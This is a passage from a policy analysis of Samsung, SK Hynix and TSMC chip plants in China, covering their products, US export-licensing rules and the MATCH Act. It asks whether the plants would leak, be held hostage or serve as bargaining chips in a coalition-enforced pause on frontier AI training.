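# Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC Chip Plants in China: Leak, Hostage or Bargaining Chip in an Enforced AI Pause

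## The four plants and what they make

Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), three of the world's largest chipmakers, all make chips in China. The two South Korean companies make memory chips, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi and Dalian. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs, runs a plant in Nanjing. The key machines in these plants come from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Shipments of American tools to all four plants now depend on one-year US licences, which replaced a standing permission at the start of 2026.

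This pattern of ownership would matter if the states that supply advanced chips and chipmaking tools tried to use their control of those supplies to impose a halt on training the most capable AI systems, after China had refused to accept one. What role would the plants that their own firms run in China then play?

An enforced pause here means a halt or cap on training frontier AI systems (the most capable of their day) that some states impose on others by withholding what the training needs. The supplier coalition is the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose firms dominate advanced chips and chipmaking tools. On one view the plants would be a leak, through which Chinese organisations obtain chips, tools or know-how that the coalition means to withhold. On another they would be a hostage, because Beijing could seize them or put pressure on them and so make their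 owners' home governments reluctant to enforce a pause. They might also be a bargaining chip, which the coalition could offer to keep supplied, or threaten to cut off, in return for Chinese compliance. All three views come from the debate over export controls on China, and applying them to an AI pause is an inference.

How well any of them fits depends first on what comes out of the plants.

### What each kind of chip does in an AI data centre

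Logic chips perform calculations, and memory chips hold the data. AI accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), are logic chips that perform many calculations in parallel, and they do most of the arithmetic in training an AI model. SK Hynix's prospectus for its American share listing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), describes three tiers of memory in an AI server.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits right beside the accelerator. It is a stack of DRAM chips with vertical wiring through the silicon. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Ordinary DRAM forms the middle tier, next to the server's central processor, which schedules the work and prepares the data. NAND flash, the bottom tier, is slower but keeps data without power. Manufacturers build it into solid-state drives, and the heavy-duty versions for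 data centres are called enterprise drives.

A training run uses all three. The training data sits on the drives until the central processor loads it into DRAM and sorts it into batches. The accelerators then process each batch, reading the model's parameters from HBM. At intervals the operators save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, to the drives so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. Operators are also starting to use drives after training. When a finished model answers users, they can move the stored context of a conversation from working memory to drives, which frees the more expensive memory for computing.

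HBM is the tier that limits performance. Accelerators can calculate faster than ordinary memory can deliver data to them, a problem engineers call the memory wall, and HBM addresses this with a much wider data path. Buyers paid more than five times as much per gigabyte for HBM as for traditional DRAM in 2025, according to Gartner figures cited by SK Hynix. A developer without HBM has no comparable substitute, whereas one without the newest NAND can use more drives of an older type, or hard disks, and accept lower speed and a larger electricity bill. How much a plant could help or hurt an enforced pause therefore depends a good deal on where its product sits in this stack.

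Engineers measure progress differently for each kind of chip. For logic chips they use the process node, a label such as 16-nanometre for a generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller numbers mark newer generations, which fit more transistors in the same area, but manufacturers define the labels differently, so the numbers are not exactly comparable between firms. DRAM makers use letters to distinguish generations within the "10-nanometre class", where 1z is the third generation, 1a the fourth and 1c the sixth. For NAND the usual measure is the number of layers of memory cells stacked vertically. A chip with more layers stores more data in the same area.

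These differences determine which machines a plant needs. A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on a wafer, the 12-inch silicon disc that a plant later cuts into chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older type. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and can print finer lines in a single pass. Makers of the most advanced logic chips rely on EUV, and so does SK Hynix for its newer DRAM. NAND makers don't use it because they increase density by building upwards. The difficult steps for them are depositing hundreds of thin films and etching deep, narrow holes through them. 快科技's *三星、SK海力士加码中国NAND* (2026), an August report from a Chinese technology site, says Samsung has decided to buy more etching tools for Xi'an.

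### Xi'an and Dalian: storage

Samsung's Xi'an site has two fabrication plants (fabs), both of which make NAND. The second opened in 2020, according to 凤凰网's *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (2026), a report from the Chinese news portal Phoenix that draws on the Korean business press. The first fab makes the eighth generation of Samsung's NAND, with 236 layers. The second has lines for the much older sixth generation, some of which Samsung is converting to the ninth, with 286 layers. Reuters described Xi'an in October 2026 as making NAND of about 200 layers, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*. That figure is best read as a round number, since the site makes several generations at once.

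Public estimates put Xi'an's share of Samsung's NAND production between 30 and 40 per cent, and are too inconsistent for a more precise figure. Reuters put it at about 40 per cent of output. The market researcher TrendForce, cited by 凤凰网, puts the Chinese share at 30 to 35 per cent. Korean press reports say the two fabs will handle about 100,000 wafers a month once the conversion ends, or roughly a third of Samsung's NAND capacity. The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. A wafer with more layers holds more data, so a plant's share of a company's wafers can differ from its share of the storage the company ships.

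Samsung wants the new lines in Xi'an for enterprise drives. TrendForce expects such drives to rise from 45 per cent of world NAND demand in 2026 to 57 per cent in 2027, while demand from personal computers falls. Samsung already sells one drive built on the 286-layer generation, the PM1763, and advertises that the drive can transfer a large language model in about 1.4 seconds. Xi'an is therefore becoming a supplier to AI data centres, though only of storage.

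Dalian also makes NAND. SK Hynix acquired the plant through a 2020 agreement to buy Intel's NAND business. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report, values the deal at $9 billion. The deal also included Intel's solid-state drive business, patents and research staff. SK Hynix took over the plant in December 2021 and made its last payment in March 2025. Its California-based subsidiary Solidigm operates Dalian and has no other NAND plant.

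The chips from Dalian have 192 layers, fewer than the 238 and 321 of SK Hynix's newer products, although the company wants to move the plant to 240 or more. TrendForce estimates that Chinese plants produce 40 to 45 per cent of SK Hynix's NAND. In practice this is an estimate for Dalian alone, because the fab list in SK Hynix's prospectus shows no other NAND fab in China. The company had 18.5 per cent of the world NAND market by revenue in early 2026, so Dalian probably accounts for something like 8 per cent of the world's supply. (The calculation mixes revenue with volume and is good only as an order of magnitude.)

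Dalian's capacity is harder to establish. 快科技 reported that SK Hynix aims to equip the plant's second building for about 30,000 wafers a month, and that the expansion would raise capacity by about half. If both figures describe the same addition, the plant now processes around 60,000 wafers a month. SK Hynix still needs American licences for the tools that would fill the empty space.

China's merger regulator approved the Intel deal on condition that SK Hynix keep up production, price reasonably and help a competitor enter the Chinese market for enterprise drives. The conditions run for five years from December 2021, after which SK Hynix may ask the regulator to remove them.

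### Wuxi: working memory

Wuxi is the biggest of the memory plants by wafer count. SK Hynix started its first fab there in 2006 and another in 2019, and both make DRAM. The plant has a capacity of 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month and makes 30 to 40 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM, according to a January 2026 article from the Korean trade paper ETNews, which SemiWiki (2026) carries in translation. CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, runs three plants of about 100,000 wafers a month each, according to *中 CXMT 점유율 10% 추격…삼성·SK, 수십조 증설 서두른다* (권, 2026), so Wuxi alone has about three-fifths of CXMT's capacity. Wuxi probably makes a little under a tenth of the world's DRAM, based on its share of SK Hynix's output and SK Hynix's 29 per cent of world DRAM revenue, allowing for the HBM that inflates the revenue figure.

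About 90 per cent of Wuxi's capacity now runs on the 1a generation, after a two-year conversion from 1z. SK Hynix's 1a process includes an EUV step, and export restrictions keep EUV machines out of China. The company therefore carries out that step in Korea and the rest in Wuxi, accepting the freight costs and added complexity. This arrangement was still in place in January 2026. It makes that capacity dependent on machines in Korea, and the South Korean government can restrict the use of those machines without Beijing's consent.

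Wuxi makes general-purpose DRAM. SK Hynix reserves its most advanced work for Korea, where it plans to upgrade its Icheon fabs to 1c and has opened a new fab at Cheongju, equipped with EUV, mainly for HBM. This division of labour matters a great deal for a pause. SK Hynix is the world's largest HBM supplier, with 56.4 per cent of the market by revenue in early 2026, and a casual reader could easily assume that its largest Chinese plant has a part in that business. What the company and the trade press describe is a plant for the middle tier of memory. (Since HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, a plant that makes good DRAM does have some of the relevant skills. That is a point about what Wuxi could become, and it needs separate treatment.)

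### Nanjing: older logic

TSMC's Nanjing plant is the only one of the four that makes logic chips, and the one its owner could most easily do without. It began production in 2018. Taiwan's economics ministry estimates that Nanjing holds roughly 3 per cent of TSMC's total capacity (Hawkins and Lee, 2025, *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies*). Its share of revenue was smaller, about 2.4 per cent in 2024 according to heise's *Fab in China*, as expected for a plant that makes older, cheaper chips.

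The most advanced process at TSMC's Nanjing plant is 16-nanometre, which reached the market more than a decade ago. Designers of leading AI accelerators have long since moved to newer nodes, and the plant currently has no part in TSMC's leading-edge accelerator business. It can still make a wide range of useful processors, and it is unclear from the node alone whether an AI developer under embargo could make use of 16-nanometre chips in large numbers.

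The table sets the four side by side.

| | Xi'an | Dalian | Wuxi | Nanjing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Samsung | SK Hynix, through Solidigm | SK Hynix | TSMC |
| Opened or bought | Second fab opened 2020 | Bought from Intel; takeover in December 2021 | 2006; another fab in 2019 | 2018 |
| Product | NAND | NAND | DRAM | Logic |
| Technology level | About 200 layers on average; 286 on the newest lines | 192 layers | About 90% on 1a, with the EUV step in Korea | 16-nanometre and older |
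| Wafers per month | About 100,000 after the current conversion | About 60,000 (inferred) | 180,000–190,000 | — |
| Share of owner's output | 30–40% of NAND | 40–45% of NAND | 30–40% of DRAM | About 3% of total capacity |
| Typical use | Data-centre drives, phones, PCs | Data-centre drives | General-purpose working memory | Customers' older chip designs |
| Source | 凤凰网; 권 | 快科技; 권; 凤凰网 | SemiWiki; SK Hynix | Hawkins and Lee; heise |

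None of the four plants supplies leading accelerators or HBM, the two components a coalition would most want to withhold. A pause that relied on withholding them would not fail merely because the plants kept running as they do today. The harder cases are those where someone changes what the plants make or moves their tools and engineers elsewhere.

### Why the firms are in China, and who buys the chips

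The memory makers built plants in China, where many of their customers were. SK Hynix's sales offices in China brought in 30.9 per cent of its revenue in 2023, before a boom in HBM sales to American firms reduced that share. In the second quarter of 2026 Samsung still held 33.5 per cent of the Chinese NAND market and SK Hynix 17 per cent, though the Chinese company YMTC had overtaken both, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that 권 cites.

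Suppliers are another attraction. In Global Times' *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026), Chinese analysts say that packaging firms, substrate makers and materials suppliers are concentrated around the existing plants. They also say that a company can convert an existing line within a year, while a new fab takes three to five years. Global Times is a state newspaper with an incentive to promote China as a location, but Samsung's decision to convert old lines in Xi'an is consistent with the claim about speed. Dalian is an exception because Intel chose the site and SK Hynix inherited it.

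The firms also built more than fabs in China. *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You*, a newsletter analysis from Culpium, stresses how broad the company's Chinese business has become, which includes packaging, testing and a contract-manufacturing joint venture as well as memory plants. SK Hynix employs 11,333 people in China, nearly a quarter of its workforce, though it has considered selling a stake in its Chongqing packaging plant. Other foreign-owned chip plants in China include Intel's packaging and testing site in Chengdu and Micron's in Xi'an. The Taiwanese contract manufacturer UMC also has plants in China, and the industry association SEMI has listed it among the companies adding capacity there.

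It is not fully clear where the finished chips go. SK Hynix booked 68.8 per cent of its 2025 revenue through sales offices in the United States and 19.7 per cent through offices in China. These figures suggest, but do not establish, that most of the memory from Wuxi and Dalian leaves the country, because they record the location of the sales office rather than the final user, and because expensive HBM from Korea raises the American total.

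The companies' statements suggest that the plants export a lot. Samsung told Reuters that the Xi'an upgrade is meant to meet growing demand from global customers, including those in the United States. Song Hyun-jong, a president of SK Hynix, told investors in 2025 that the Chinese plants matter to the world's memory supply as well as to the company's own. If the companies are right, a coalition that cut off the plants would also reduce the supply of storage and working memory for its own data centres, at a time when Goldman Sachs sees one of the tightest memory markets in more than 15 years.

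## US export rules for the plants, from the 2022 waivers to annual licences

The four plants now need annual licences, the latest change to export rules that date back to October 2022. These rules largely determine how fast a supplier coalition could cut the plants off, and whether it would need a new law to do so.

### How US law reaches a Korean plant in China

American export controls apply to goods and technology, whoever owns them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, and an item "subject to" those regulations stays subject to them wherever it goes. BIS can require a licence when a Californian company exports an etching machine, again when a dealer in Singapore ships it on to Xi'an (a re-export), and again if Samsung passes it to another company in the same city (an in-country transfer). The same rules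 cover software, drawings and process recipes. They apply regardless of Samsung's nationality, though its nationality matters a good deal when officials decide whether to grant a licence.

The regulations can also cover machines made outside the United States. A foreign machine is covered if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 per cent. Under the foreign direct product rule, it is also covered if its maker produced it directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology. Almost every maker of advanced chip tools relies on something American, so the rule could in principle cover most of the world's supply.

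In practice, Washington has not applied its controls to every foreign-made tool. When BIS extended the direct product rule to many chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and a number of other countries, on the understanding that the main toolmaking countries among them would run their own controls. It did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. An etching machine that Tokyo Electron ships from Japan to Xi'an therefore normally needs only Japanese permission, while one from Lam Research in California needs American permission. US licences cover much but not all of each plant's equipment.

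The regulations also require American citizens, residents and companies to get permission before supporting advanced chip production in China, even when no American goods are involved. This requirement affects the engineers who install and maintain the machines.

### The 2022 thresholds

In its October 2022 rules, BIS defined which chip plants in China count as advanced, with a separate test for each kind of chip. All four plants meet the test for the chips they make.

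| Kind of chip | Threshold in October 2022 | What the plants make |
|---|---|---|
| NAND | 128 layers or more | Xi'an: 236 and 286 layers, with older lines at about 128. Dalian: 192 layers |
| DRAM | 18-nanometre half-pitch or less | Wuxi: mostly 1a, roughly a 14-nanometre process |
| Logic | 16/14-nanometre or smaller, or any non-planar transistor | Nanjing: 16-nanometre with non-planar transistors, plus older processes below the threshold |

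(The half-pitch is half the distance between repeating lines on the chip. A non-planar transistor rises above the surface of the silicon, which gives better control of the current at small sizes.)

If a plant crosses a threshold, exporters need a licence to send it any item subject to the regulations that they know will help make the advanced chips. This includes ordinary spare parts that they could send almost anywhere else in China without a licence. For a plant below the threshold, exporters need licences only for the items that BIS controls by name.

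The levels were close to the best that Chinese chipmakers could manage at the time. YMTC was making 128-layer NAND, and SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, had a 14-nanometre process. The foreign plants were at least as advanced, so any threshold that covered the Chinese chipmakers would also cover them. BIS therefore adopted a licensing policy that presumed denial for Chinese-owned plants but judged applications case by case for plants whose owners were headquartered in the United States or allied countries.

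None of the thresholds depends on whether a chip is useful for training AI. A 200-layer NAND chip counts as advanced whether it is used in a phone or a data centre. In December 2024 BIS came a little closer to an AI test when it redefined advanced DRAM by cell size, storage density and the number of vertical connections through each chip. Such connections are a feature of HBM. Wuxi's 1a chips ordinarily have none, but they are dense enough to count as advanced under the new definition.

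### From waivers to validated end-user status

Under case-by-case review, the plants would still have needed a licence for nearly every American part. Within days of issuing the October 2022 rules, the US government therefore gave the three companies one-year authorizations to keep supplying their plants. These kept production running, but a chip plant takes years to recover its cost, and a company can hardly plan to convert one when its permission may lapse before the tools arrive.

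The longer-term answer was validated end-user (VEU) status, a US authorization that lets a named plant abroad receive listed controlled items without a licence for each shipment. BIS had created the programme in 2007, and both Korean companies were already in it. The Federal Register's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) reproduces entries that go back to 2010 for Wuxi and 2013 for Xi'an. On 17 October 2023 BIS widened the scope of both authorizations. Samsung could now bring in every item subject to the regulations that it needed to develop or produce NAND, and SK Hynix could do the same for DRAM. The one large exception was EUV equipment, with its specially designed parts, software and technology. BIS also lifted the October 2022 restrictions on advanced plants and on American staff for both sites.

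The authorizations set no limit on layers, process generation or capacity. Under American law, Samsung could have taken Xi'an from 128 layers to 286 and doubled its output without filing an application. The authorizations did restrict products and locations. Xi'an's did not cover DRAM, and each entry gave a street address. The 2023 rule did not affect Dalian, which had a separate entry on the list, still under Intel's name. TSMC received VEU status for Nanjing in 2024, but the government never added it to the public list.

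A committee drawn from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, among others, reviewed each candidate for the status. Under the programme's general rules, a plant certifies in writing that it understands the restrictions and has procedures to comply with them, and it agrees to let American officials inspect the site. It may use the goods only for civil purposes and cannot pass them on without authorization. Suppliers keep records, and those who ship from third countries file annual reports.

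That civil-use condition would be of limited use in an AI pause, because BIS framed it to keep American tools away from military production, and training a commercial language model is a civil purpose. The wording appears to let Samsung's Xi'an plant sell drives to a Chinese AI developer that had ignored a pause, though no official seems to have had reason to test that reading. A coalition that wanted to restrict who could buy the plant's output would have to write that limit separately.

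### The 2025 revocation

On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was ending the arrangement. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), followed on 2 September and took effect on 31 December. It removed three companies from the list: Samsung's in Xi'an, SK Hynix's in Wuxi, and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), which SK Hynix had been running for more than three years. TSMC had never been on the list. The US government notified it separately that its Nanjing plant would also lose its status on 31 December.

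BIS expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year as a result, or roughly four every working day. It put the added paperwork at 495 hours a year, based on 29.7 minutes for each electronic form. That is a tiny burden for companies of this size, but the estimate leaves out the wait for a decision and the risk of refusal, which would worry a plant manager.

The US government's stated reasons were mostly about fairness between companies. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the department called VEU status a "Biden-era loophole" and said that no American-owned fab had the same privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, said the government wanted to close loopholes that put US companies at a disadvantage. The announcement contains no claim that any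 of the plants had diverted tools or leaked technology, and it does not mention AI. The fairness argument is also incomplete, because although an American memory maker such as Micron gains if its Korean rivals have a harder time in China, American toolmakers stand to lose orders to Japanese ones.

The same announcement said that BIS intended to approve licence applications that would let the companies operate their existing fabs in China, but not those that would expand capacity or upgrade technology. This statement of intent was not binding, and the department did not define "upgrade". Samsung's conversion of lines in Xi'an to 286 layers looks like an upgrade in the ordinary sense of the word, so it is unclear from the text alone whether officials have kept to the policy.

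China's commerce ministry immediately objected to the revocation and promised to take the measures it thought necessary to protect the companies' interests. Its position has changed little since. When American lawmakers moved to add new export controls to the annual defence bill in July 2026, Beijing again called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

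Around the turn of the year Washington gave all three companies an annual licence for 2026, which covers a plant's expected needs for twelve months within set quantities, so they did not end up filing 1,000 separate applications. Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of Reuters reporting from October, reports that these yearly licences limit how far the two Korean firms can re-equip. Samsung told Reuters that it was carrying out its upgrade in close contact with Washington. According to AsiaOne, US officials have held up approval of the tools for an expansion of SK Hynix's Dalian plant.

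### One etching tool under both systems

To see the practical difference, suppose Samsung orders an etching tool from Lam Research for its NAND lines in Xi'an.

Under VEU status, Lam's export staff would check that the Xi'an plant's name and address matched the public list, that the tool was for making NAND, and that Samsung's written certification was on file. Lam would then build the machine, file an electronic export declaration and ship the machine without needing an official's prior approval. Lam's engineers could fly in, install the tool and adjust it until it met specification. Lam would send replacements for worn parts in the same way for as long as the machine ran. The wait would depend on Lam's order book and on shipping.

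BIS keeps individual licences confidential, so this account of how an annual licence works is reconstructed from the general licensing procedure and the known quantity limits. Long before placing an order, Samsung has to forecast which tools, parts and materials Xi'an will need in the coming year, and in what quantities. BIS consults the other departments, and officials may approve the list, reduce it or attach conditions. Lam can ship the etching tool only after approval, and the tool counts towards the year's limit. If Samsung left the tool out of its forecast, or if the plant needs six and the licence allows five, the company has to apply again and wait. The installed tool can stay in the plant after the licence expires on 31 December, but spare parts for the next year depend on a new licence.

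Officials also have to decide what the tool is for, which they never had to do under VEU status. A plant that replaces a worn-out etching machine will usually buy the current model, which can often cut deeper holes. The same purchase could keep a 236-layer line running or help convert it to 286 layers. The policy of allowing operation but refusing upgrades therefore depends on what Samsung tells officials about its plans and on whether anyone checks afterwards.

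Two of these changes would be important in a pause. Quantity limits make it harder for a plant to stockpile spare parts, which it could do freely under VEU status. American goods will also now stop flowing to the plants unless Washington renews the permission each year, whereas before 2026 they kept flowing unless Washington acted to stop them.

VEU status was never very secure, because BIS could withdraw it by a final rule without consulting the public, and it did so with 120 days' notice. But a revocation is a visible event that the companies and their governments can fight. BIS can refuse or delay the renewal of an annual licence with much less effort.

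### The MATCH Act and its exemption for foreign owners

The executive branch has done all of this so far, and it can also undo it. In April 2026, members of both houses of Congress introduced versions of the MATCH Act (the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act). According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, the bill aims to write the core of the existing equipment controls into law and to make the Netherlands and Japan match them. The largest gap between the allies concerns servicing. American toolmakers may not maintain machines in Chinese-owned advanced fabs, but the Dutch lithography company ASML and Tokyo Electron still do.

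The most detailed House text is the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Michael Baumgartner offered to the defence bill in June. It would give officials 90 days to identify "key chokepoint" equipment, roughly meaning tools that China cannot yet make in volume at comparable quality. This would include at least the advanced tools that BIS already controls by name. Meanwhile, diplomats would ask allied governments to adopt the same controls. After 240 days, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to the exports of any ally that had not done so, for instance through the direct product rule. It could delay this deadline once, by up to 60 days.

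The scheme centres on countrywide controls, which restrict exports of an item to any destination in a country, whoever owns the plant. Read strictly, such a control would cut off the plants in Xi'an, Dalian, Wuxi and Nanjing along with their Chinese competitors. The June amendment avoids this by defining "countrywide controls" more narrowly. Its definition excludes exports to a manufacturing facility that existed when the Act became law and that "remains owned and operated" by a company based outside the countries of concern, if the company's ultimate parent is also based outside them. The countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

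The amendment also restricts exports to particular plants. Allied governments would have to presume denial for almost any export to a "key semiconductor manufacturing facility", and require licences for servicing there. The four plants meet the first two conditions of the definition because they are in China and make advanced chips. They do not meet the third, which excludes existing plants that remain under foreign ownership and uses nearly the same words as the countrywide exemption.

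A site can count as a key facility in two other ways, neither of which has an ownership exemption. One covers the plants of certain Chinese companies that Congress singled out in 2022, which ChinaTalk lists as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The other covers Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC belong to neither group, so the June amendment exempts their plants from both sets of restrictions.

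However, the countrywide definition's exemption mentions only "exports", while the definition itself covers exports, re-exports, in-country transfers and servicing. American law defines exports and re-exports separately, and shipping a Dutch machine to Wuxi would be a re-export, so on a literal reading the controls could still apply to it. The drafters probably did not intend that, because the exemption would then fail to cover much of the equipment these plants need, but a company would want written confirmation that re-exports are exempt.

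The text could also be clearer about which company must be "headquartered outside" China. Local subsidiaries with addresses in China run the plants in Xi'an and Wuxi. If the phrase meant the subsidiary, hardly any foreign plant in the country would qualify, so the sensible reading is that the Korean parent is the owner and operator. It is uncertain whether the half-empty second building in Dalian is part of a facility that already "existed".

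The effect of a change in ownership is much clearer. If Beijing seized the Wuxi plant or forced its sale to a Chinese buyer, the plant would lose both exemptions. It would probably also lose them if Beijing left the ownership unchanged but put in its own managers, because the foreign company has to operate the plant as well as own it. Under the June text, a seizure would therefore subject the plant to American and allied restrictions without another vote in Congress.

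The exemption would keep the plants out of the new mandatory controls, but it would not restore VEU status or abolish the annual licence, which rests on older powers. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has the same ownership exemption in its definition of countrywide controls, and it states that the Commerce Department keeps its existing authority. If a coalition wanted to stop supplying the plants during a pause, Washington could still refuse the next licences. Getting Japan and the Netherlands to stop as well would be harder, since the Act would put no pressure on them to cut off plants that it exempts.

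### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. In July the House passed its version of the 2027 defence bill by 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House and Senate then had to agree on a common text. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the defence bill for the first time, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

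His approval was the last one the measures needed before they could go into the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a 4 December report that draws on Bloomberg. Congressional leaders had already agreed to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. Allies would have the Senate's 150 days to align their controls, rather than the 240 days in the June amendment. Negotiators had also softened the rule on servicing, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. That may only partly reassure ASML. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) notes that the company could already face renewed American pressure to reduce its sales to China.

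As of 4 December 2026, the bill had not become law and its final text was not public. The ownership exemption will probably survive, because the Senate bill and the June amendment both contain it and the reported compromises concern other clauses. However, American Compass describes the version in the Senate's package of amendments as stronger than the one the House committee approved, and a stronger bill might define the exemption more narrowly. It is unclear how long the controls would last. ChinaTalk expected the Act to make them almost impossible for a president to reverse, but the June amendment would have expired after five years. If the president signs the bill before the end of December and the 150-day deadline for allied governments is still in it, that deadline will fall in May 2027.

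## The view that the plants are a leak

Supporters of the MATCH Act make the fullest public case that American and allied chip tools in China end up helping Chinese chipmakers. Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the bill's two lead Senate sponsors, called the existing rules "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies" (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). An entity-based restriction names particular companies, so it works only if officials know who really ends up with a machine. A countrywide control depends only on which country the machine goes to, which is harder to disguise.

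In the same release, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the tools matter for AI because China can't make advanced chips without American and allied equipment. He said China has exploited gaps in the allies' rules to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of it. The House sponsors made a similar argument in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026). Baumgartner spoke of "back doors", and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, cited the committee's investigation into how China had bought tools through loopholes.

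None of them mentions the four plants. Extending the argument to Xi'an or Wuxi requires a further claim, roughly that a licensed foreign plant is a legal way for restricted tools to enter China, and that once the tools are there, with local engineers trained to run them, Washington can't fully control who benefits. That claim is plausible, but the bill's drafters didn't go that far, since the Senate bill and the June amendment both exempt existing plants that stay in foreign hands. Perhaps they thought the risk was small or wanted to avoid a quarrel with Seoul and Taipei.

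Commerce Department officials have been stricter. In late October 2026 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to China for upgrades or extra capacity, according to AsiaOne, though the department had not formally refused SK Hynix's request to equip the empty space at Dalian. SK Hynix says it would only be filling an existing cleanroom, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). That won't reassure anyone worried about a leak, because equipping the cleanroom would still add chip production in China.

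### The commercial argument is a different one

Kessler's position doesn't by itself show that he fears a leak. The Bureau of Industry and Security had defended the end of VEU status in 2025 as fair to American companies. It could also have removed the unfairness by giving American-owned fabs in China the same privilege, but that would have made any leak worse.

The bureau had publicly justified sparing the plants as a way to protect supply. It said in 2023 that it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supply chains, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole'*. The commercial and security arguments both favour refusing upgrades at Dalian, but evidence that Micron faces unfair competition does not show that anything has leaked. Judging that requires looking at how a leak would happen.

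### Chips sold to Chinese data centres

The simplest way is a legitimate sale, in which a Chinese AI developer orders drives or server memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The two companies together held about half of the Chinese NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, so some of their memory almost certainly ends up in Chinese data centres. The market figures don't show how much of it came from Xi'an or Dalian, or how much went into AI clusters.

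The plant's location hardly matters in normal times, because Samsung can ship the same memory from Korea, but it would matter more under an enforced pause. Korean customs officers can stop a shipment to Shanghai, but a chip sent from Xi'an to a Chinese drive assembler never crosses a border that the coalition controls. Seoul would have to order Samsung's head office to stop the sale, and the Chinese subsidiary would have to obey despite pressure from Chinese officials to go ahead.

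However, when Samsung sells a drive in China, it often takes that sale from a Chinese rival. Chipmakers use sales revenue to build their next plants, and their engineers learn to waste fewer wafers during long production runs. By this reasoning, the foreign plants hold Chinese rivals back, and a coalition that closed the plants would give those rivals customers.

The argument is weaker during a shortage. When buyers want more memory than the industry can make, YMTC and CXMT can sell whatever they produce, whether or not Samsung also makes chips in China. Closing the foreign plants would raise the Chinese firms' prices at first, but their output would rise only after they had spent the profits on new fabs. YMTC also overtook both Korean firms in China while the plants were running, so the plants have at most slowed it. In enterprise drives, China's conditions for the Dalian purchase oblige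 SK Hynix to help a rival.

### Know-how carried off by staff

A memory chip takes hundreds of process steps, each with its own equipment settings. Engineers find settings that work by running wafers and measuring what went wrong, which is slow and expensive. Someone who leaves with those settings can spare a new employer much of that work. South Korean prosecutors have brought a series of cases alleging this, but only some concern the plants in China, and closing the Wuxi plant would not stop an engineer in Korea from taking settings to a new employer.

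One conviction does involve an employee of SK Hynix's subsidiary in China. In 2022 he printed and photographed files from the company's internal document system after receiving job offers from firms including HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. Asia Business Daily's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months* and Baek's *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets* (2026) both report that he used some of the material in his résumé. He was convicted of leaking secrets about image sensors, the chips that turn light into a digital picture, whereas the Wuxi and Dalian plants make memory chips. Neither report names the site where he worked.

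He had also taken material on hybrid bonding, a way of joining stacked chips directly that is important for HBM. The courts acquitted him on that charge because the technology didn't meet the government's definition of an "advanced technology", but that doesn't prove the documents were harmless. Of all the details in these cases, this one best supports the leak view, because SK Hynix keeps its HBM work in Korea, yet an employee in China could apparently get documents about it.

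A better-known case concerns the Xi'an plant itself. Choi Jinseog worked at Samsung for 17 years, left in 2001 and later became a senior technology executive at SK Hynix. In 2018 his Singapore consultancy, Jin Semiconductor, won a contract to help the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn set up a chip plant in China. Prosecutors announced charges against him on 12 June 2023, saying he had stolen data that cost Samsung more than $200 million to develop.

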